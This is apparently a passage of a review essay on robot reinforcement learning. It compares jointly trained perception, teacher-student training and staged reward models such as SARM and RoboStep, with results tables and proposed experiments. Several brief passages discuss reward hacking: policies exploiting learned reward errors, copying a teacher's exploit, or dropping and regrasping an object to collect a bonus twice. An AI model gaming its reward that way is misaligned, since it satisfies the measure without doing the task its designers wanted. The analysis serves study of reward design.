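*End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of joint training better than most studies. It presents JESSI, a system for robots that move among pedestrians. JESSI's perception module estimates where nearby people are and how fast they are moving, and passes these estimates and their uncertainty to the policy. The input is a series of laser distance scans, so the results may not carry over to cameras.

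The reward was hand-written. The agent received 1 for reaching the goal, −0.5 for hitting a person, and a smaller penalty for coming within 20 cm of someone. Further terms rewarded progress and discouraged sharp turns.

All three versions started with the same perception module, trained for about 20 hours on the true positions and speeds of simulated people. In the joint version, the whole network then trained on

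total loss = reinforcement learning loss + 0.05 × perception loss

The second version used the same loss but kept gradients, the signals that adjust each layer, from passing from the policy into the perception module, so only the perception loss could change that module. The third version froze the module. Van Der Meer and colleagues tested all three in cluttered scenes with walls and in a more open setting. "Distance kept" is the share of the route on which the robot stayed more than half a metre from everyone.

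| Version | Success, cluttered | Success, open | Distance kept, cluttered | Distance kept, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 94.2% | 99.9% | 90.1% | 89.7% |
| Blocked gradients | 94.9% | 99.8% | 88.2% | 87.5% |
| Frozen perception | 95.1% | 100.0% | 87.9% | 87.9% |

The success rates are too close to favour any version. Joint training kept the robot slightly further from people, perhaps because the penalty for close passes could now improve its perception of the people who mattered most. The other two versions reached the goal a little faster.

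Explicitly estimating people's positions mattered more than the choice among the three versions. A plain end-to-end network without the perception module succeeded in 86.3% of cluttered episodes. Much of the gap came from collisions with obstacles, and adding JESSI's limits on unsafe actions raised its success rate to 92.9%. The network still kept its distance from people on only 85.0% of the route in cluttered scenes and 80.7% in open ones. Van Der Meer and colleagues could train the whole JESSI system together and still read its estimates of where people were.

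### Copying a teacher that doesn't need to look

Teacher-student training avoids the difficulty of learning vision and control at the same time. Rudin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Parkour in the wild*, used it to train a four-legged robot to cross obstacles. Nine teachers, each a specialist in one kind of terrain, learned in simulation with nearly perfect maps of the ground. A single student then learned to copy them using images from four depth cameras, which record the distance to each point in view. The student controlled the robot while the teacher for that terrain supplied the correct actions, and training minimised

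loss = sum of (student's action − teacher's action)²

Finally, the student learned directly from the depth images by reinforcement learning. Both phases that used a reward had a hand-written one, with terms for reaching a target position and penalties for collisions, high torques and unwanted movements. The table shows success rates in simulation. For the two new terrains, the teacher column shows the best result of any teacher.

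| Terrain | Teacher | Student after copying | Student after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the nine original terrains | 96.0% | 85.8% | 99.1% |
| Stepping stones | 98.8% | 73.0% | 98.8% |
| New scans of real rubble | 44.8% | 14.9% | 94.9% |
| Climb across a gap | 0% | 10.2% | 82.0% |

The last phase included scans of other rubble piles and more obstacle courses, so more varied practice explains part of the improvement on the new terrains. On the original nine terrains, the student outperformed the teachers it had copied, even though it had less information about the ground.

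Training a student policy to copy a teacher doesn't reward it for getting a good view. In the climbing task, the teacher walked right up to a box before lifting its legs, because its map showed the top of the box from anywhere. A student that copied this had to step onto a surface its cameras couldn't see. After reinforcement learning, the student stopped further away and tilted its body until the top came into view.

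The same network did much worse when trained from scratch with reinforcement learning alone. It learned slowly and never solved some of the terrains. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not entirely fair, since this version had no earlier training. When they switched from copying to reinforcement learning, performance steadily fell at first. They stopped the decline by training the value function for a while with the policy frozen. The experiment supports copying first, then using end-to-end training to correct habits that suit the teacher's information better than the student's.

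Trisovic and colleagues dealt with the same problem by changing the teacher. Their teacher is a planning program for a racing car, given complete information about the track. At each step it plans a fast route and a safe one that stays within the camera's field of view, and both must begin with the same movement. The student is a simpler planner, and a neural network sets its priorities from the noisy output of a separate perception module. On tracks not used in training, the student came close to the teacher's lap times with over 90% less computation per step. It learned by imitation, without a reward. Comparing the student with its teacher doesn't show whether an end-to-end policy would have driven faster.

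### How a learned reward could change the result

None of the studies discussed here keeps a learned reward fixed and changes only the policy's input or the way its perception is trained. Singh and colleagues changed both the reward and the input in their cloth-draping comparison. Krack and colleagues paired an image-based reward model with policies that received object positions, but did not compare them with a camera-based policy.

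A learned reward could weaken the case for joint training, because errors in the reward would also affect the vision layers. Suppose a reward model gives equal scores for opening the middle drawer and the upper one. Training then provides little signal for telling the drawers apart, and the policy's encoder may discard the difference. A separate module trained to locate each drawer would preserve it. The policy could still open the wrong drawer, but after the reward was corrected, only the control layers would need retraining.

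Training perception separately would not help if the policy and the reward model shared an encoder that missed a detail, such as a drawer still being open by a centimetre. In a teacher-student design, the student copies any exploit of the reward model that the teacher has learned.

A direct test could train three kinds of policy on the simulated cabinet from *CriticHack*: one that learns vision and control jointly, one with the same network but frozen vision layers, and one that receives exact object positions. Each kind would train separately on one frozen reward model and on the simulator's ground-truth reward, with the same algorithm and number of episodes. The starting policies should have similar rates of success and wrong-object failure, because those rates strongly affect which behaviors training makes more common. The same design could later test rewards divided into steps.

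The quantity of interest is how much the advantage of joint training changes with the reward:

change = (joint − frozen, learned reward) − (joint − frozen, ground-truth reward)

Suppose that with the ground-truth reward, joint training succeeds in 85% of episodes and frozen perception in 75%, but with the learned reward, the rates are 65% and 70%. Joint training's advantage falls from 10 percentage points to −5, a drop of 15 points, so the learned reward would have reversed the ranking. Wrong-object failures need the same calculation.

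The test would need several runs of each policy. *CriticHack* used eight runs per reward and measured a difference in wrong-object failures with an uncertainty of 3.3 points. The change above is one difference subtracted from another, so if the runs vary by a similar amount, its uncertainty would be about √2 × 3.3 = 4.7 points. Eight runs of each policy would be enough to detect a change of 15 points, but probably not one of 5.

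## One progress score compared with rewards given step by step

Engineers can also build the reward in stages. A robot folding a T-shirt, for example, has to take it from a pile, flatten it, fold it and put it away. A general progress score measures progress through the whole task with a single number, while a staged reward tracks the current step and measures progress within it. Lee and colleagues call such long, multi-step tasks an important direction for future reward models because progress on them is harder to estimate.

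### Progress within each stage

Elapsed time is a poor label for long tasks. Flattening a shirt may take one movement or ten, depending on how it lands. As Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SARM*, point out, time labels can therefore give the same flattened shirt a progress of 0.2 in one recording and 0.8 in another. Their annotators marked where each stage starts and ends. Each stage then received the average share of time it takes across all the recordings, and the target for a frame is

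progress = shares of finished stages + share of current stage × fraction of it completed

In the larger of two datasets, grabbing the shirt takes 5% of the time, moving it to the centre 5%, flattening 25%, folding 55% and putting it away 10%. A flattened shirt therefore always has a progress score of 0.35, and a shirt halfway through folding has 0.35 + 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.625.

SARM uses two small networks on top of a frozen CLIP encoder. One predicts the current stage of the task from the first image of the episode, eight recent images and the robot's joint positions. The other takes the same input plus the predicted stage and estimates how much of that stage is complete. Both were trained on about 630 annotated recordings, with reversed clips added as in ReWiND.

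Chen and colleagues tested SARM on 36 attempts by a real robot, split evenly among successes, partial successes and failures. SARM put 35 in the right group, compared with 27 for ReWiND trained on the same recordings. Without reversed clips, SARM got only 30 right, even though its error on human demonstrations was slightly lower.

SARM's main use was to choose what a policy should imitate. Each action in 200 hours of folding demonstrations got a weight that depended on how quickly progress rose after it. Actions followed by a fall in progress got zero weight. The table shows successes in 12 trials for policies that started from π0.

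| Demonstrations | Flat shirt | Crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
| All, equal weights | 1 | 0 |
| Only those under two minutes | 7 | 0 |
| All, ReWiND weights | 6 | 3 |
| All, SARM weights | 10 | 8 |

Twelve trials are few, but SARM also led ReWiND halfway through training, by 7 to 1 and 6 to 1. These policies learned from recordings, so they could not exploit SARM's errors. The only reinforcement learning test was a simulated cube-picking task, where SARM's reward improved a policy that already succeeded often. However, that test compared SARM's reward with further imitation, not with an unstaged reward.

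SARM needs new annotations for every task. *SARM2* (2026) replaces the task-specific stages with 22 classes of basic action that many tasks share. Both models still combine the stages into a single score.

### A reward that switches at each step

Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *RoboStep*, keep the steps separate. Before training, GPT-5.5 receives the task description and a list of the quantities the simulator can provide. It divides the task into steps, writes a reward program for each one, and describes what the finished step should look like. During training, a smaller VLM, Qwen3.5-9B, compares the current image with earlier ones and answers whether the step is complete. If it answers yes, the program pays a bonus and switches to the next step's reward. In simplified form, the reward is

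r = φₖ(now) − φₖ(before) + b × e

Here k is the current step, φₖ measures progress within it, and b is the bonus. The term e is 1 at the moment the VLM confirms the step and 0 otherwise. The full version adds terms for safety and for conditions that must persist, such as a firm grasp.

Suppose a robot has to grasp a cube and place it on a plate, and the bonus is 1. In the first step, φ rises from 0 to 1 as the gripper reaches and grips the cube. In the second, it rises from 0 to 1 again as the cube approaches the plate.

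| Event | Active step | Change in φ | Bonus | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper moves halfway to the cube | Grasp | +0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gripper holds the cube, VLM confirms | Grasp | +0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Arm carries the cube halfway to the plate | Place | +0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Cube slips and rolls back | Place | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

After the slip, the active reward still depends on the cube's distance from the plate, so reaching for the cube again earns nothing. To fix this, Zhang and colleagues tested letting the VLM also move the task back a step. They froze policies that had trained without disturbances and that received the current step as an input. Then they made the robot drop its object or moved the target by 16 cm. The policies recovered in 3 of 200 episodes when the step stayed unchanged, 152 when the VLM corrected it, and 153 when the simulator corrected it.

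The VLM moved the step back within ten actions in 199 of the 200 episodes. Progress models often miss such losses in recordings of real policies, but the four prepared disturbances were probably easier to detect. If the step moved back during training, a policy could drop the cube and grasp it again to collect the bonus twice, unless each move back cancelled the bonus.

### Seventy-five tasks from scratch

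The main comparison covered 50 tasks from Meta-World and 19 from ManiSkill, two collections of simulated robot tasks, and six from SoftGym, which simulates cloth, rope and water. Every policy started with random behaviour and was trained with PPO. The five visual reward models were Robometer, RoboReward, TOPReward, the progress model from *Large Reward Models*, and the model from *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026). The *SOLE-R1* model writes a short explanation of what has changed in the video before it estimates progress.

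| Reward | Average success |
|---|---|
| Robometer | 4.4% |
| TOPReward | 4.5% |
| Large Reward Models | 6.5% |
| RoboReward | 8.1% |
| SOLE-R1 | 11.8% |
| True reward at the end only | 8.8% |
| RoboStep, VLM-confirmed steps | 49.0% |
| RoboStep, rule-confirmed steps | 58.8% |
| Benchmarks' own rewards | 67.0% |

For SoftGym, the averages use the benchmark's normalised performance score instead of a success rate.

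In the rule-confirmed version, conditions on the simulator's state determine when a step is complete. These rules did better than the VLM overall, but the VLM did better on cloth and rope (31.5% against 27.0%) and on water (51.9% against 39.5%). A finished fold is hard to define by the positions of thousands of particles, but an image may show it clearly. The evidence comes from only four cloth and rope tasks and two water tasks. On cloth and rope, a single true reward at the end scored 35.2%, higher than either version of RoboStep.

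### How much of the gain comes from the steps

The visual models scored images, whereas RoboStep's reward programs read exact distances, grasps and object positions from the simulator. For some ManiSkill tasks, they also read the simulator's success signal. The rewards being compared therefore differ in both their structure and the information they use.

An ablation on 18 of the tasks better isolates the effect of the reward structure. Zhang and colleagues kept the same reward terms, all based on simulator state, but in one version they activated the terms for every step at once and removed the bonuses. They also varied whether the policy received the current step as an input. In every version, rules confirmed when a step was complete.

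| Reward | Policy knows the step | Policy doesn't know the step |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 67.8% | 46.9% |
| All steps at once | 42.8% | 40.2% |

Separating the steps added 25 percentage points when the policy knew the current step, but only 7 when it didn't. Without that information, the same movement can earn different rewards, and the policy can't observe why.

Even the unseparated reward scored at least 40%, several times the visual models' scores on the full set of tasks. The task sets differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but its access to simulator state probably explains much of the gap. The benchmarks' own rewards also use that state, and they did better overall than RoboStep.

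Dividing a task into steps may matter more when the task is longer. In another experiment, where rules confirmed each step, a policy had to move an object to ten targets in a row, and it completed all 30 steps in 94% of episodes. A version without separate step rewards, bonuses or step information always succeeded with one target but never with two.

The phrase "VLM-confirmed" also overstates the VLM's contribution. In the main comparison, a rule first checks the simulator's state, and the program queries the VLM only if the step already appears complete, so the VLM can only block a switch that the rule would allow. On the 18 tasks, Zhang and colleagues also tried querying the VLM at fixed intervals, which doesn't require simulator state. Success on the Meta-World tasks was 12.7% with a query every 16 actions and 31.4% with one every 128, compared with 92.2% for rule-confirmed steps. The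 best interval gave 43.7% on the ManiSkill tasks and 28.6% on the SoftGym tasks, compared with 62.0% and 49.1% for the rules.

Asking the VLM more often gives it more chances to accept an unfinished step, which is more harmful than rejecting a finished one. Accepting an unfinished step changes the reward too early, while a rejected finished step can still be accepted at the next question. In a test with artificial errors on three tasks, rejecting 30% of finished steps lowered success from 94.0% to 66.0%, and accepting 30% of unfinished steps lowered it to 21.8%. On two of these tasks, Qwen3.5-9B itself accepted about 80% of unfinished steps, so the simulator's rules probably prevented many of the VLM's mistakes in the main comparison.

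Another advantage of RoboStep was that GPT-5.5 could revise its reward program. If a policy's success stayed below 50% on development runs, GPT-5.5 received the training results and could make changes, for up to five rounds. The visual models had no equivalent revision process, although the researchers could adjust settings such as how often to query them.

### Policies that use images

The 75-task comparison provides little evidence about learning from pixels, because its policies received object positions and other simulator measurements. In a test on five ManiSkill tasks, policies that used image features and the robot's joint readings succeeded in about 37% of episodes, compared with 67.2% for a policy with simulator measurements. The reward and the value function used simulator state in both cases.

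Zhang and colleagues also trained image-based policies in simulated copies of four real scenes, then ran them on a real robot without further training. The tasks included closing a laptop and placing a pen in a cup. At regular intervals, the VLM estimated the current step from camera images and passed it to the policy. These policies succeeded in 30 of 120 real trials, compared with 20 of 120 for policies that didn't receive the step, a difference that could be due to chance. The test shows that a robot can track its steps without a simulator, but it didn't include policies trained with a single progress score.

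### Why the same models helped with fine-tuning

Robometer averaged 4.4% in the comparison above, yet it had raised π0's success on a real robot from 20% to 85%. A likely reason is the difference in starting policies. A policy that succeeds in 20% of attempts has a 99% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts, so a coarse reward is enough if it usually ranks successes above failures. A random policy that succeeded once in 100,000 attempts would have only a 1% chance of a success in 1,000, so the reward would have to guide it towards one.

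Liang and colleagues note in their survey that using a score as a reward to shape training exposes the policy to the score's errors. The fine-tuning with Robometer limited this exposure because it only steered a frozen π0.

A success-only reward is not always enough to improve a pretrained policy, however. Schroeder and colleagues started with a policy that succeeded in 2% of attempts at a long task in a cluttered scene. Training with SOLE-R1's progress score raised the success rate to a median of 12%, while training with a success-only reward failed entirely.

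Schroeder and colleagues' main experiment also shows that a single visual score can sometimes train a policy from scratch. The policies received two camera views and the robot's joint readings, and SOLE-R1 provided the only reward. They reached at least 50% success on 24 of 40 tasks. Robometer, RoboReward and ReWiND stayed near zero in the same test, except on four Meta-World tasks. SOLE-R1's training data included simulated mistakes with known progress. When the researchers left these out and kept only expert videos and reversed clips, reward hacking increased substantially.

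SOLE-R1's 11.8% in the RoboStep comparison may therefore partly reflect how it was used. The tasks and learning algorithm were different, and the program queried SOLE-R1 only once every 64 actions and filled in the rewards between queries. Zhang and colleagues note that SOLE-R1 is particularly sensitive to such settings.

Unfamiliar images could also have caused the poor results for policies trained from scratch. Liang and colleagues trained a version of Robometer only on recordings from LIBERO, a simulated robot benchmark. On two new LIBERO tasks, policies trained from scratch learned two to four times as fast with this reward as with a success-only reward. They chose tasks that policies could eventually learn with the success-only reward, so the result may not extend to harder ones.

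### An experiment to separate the explanations

RoboStep's results leave one important combination untested:

| Information in the reward | Whole task at once | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator state | 42.8% on 18 tasks | 67.8% on 18 tasks |
| Images only | 4.4% to 11.8% on 75 tasks | Not tested |

Researchers could fill the gap by giving Robometer only the instruction for the current step, such as "grasp the cube", and letting its success output trigger the next instruction. Liang and colleagues used this design for the task with the corn and the lid, but did not compare it with a single instruction for the whole task, which would be the control here. All policies would use camera images and receive the current step from the same image-based tracker, so that only the reward differed. Researchers would use each reward to train one group of policies from scratch and another that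 already succeeds in about 20% of attempts, with the same simulator and algorithm.

If separate steps help even without simulator state, the step-by-step reward should do clearly better than the single progress score when training from scratch. If RoboStep's advantage came mostly from simulator state, both rewards should do poorly when training from scratch. If both still improve the pretrained policies, the starting policy would explain why these models worked in fine-tuning. If they fail with those policies too, unfamiliar images would become a more likely cause, and the researchers could test that by retraining Robometer on recordings from the same simulator.
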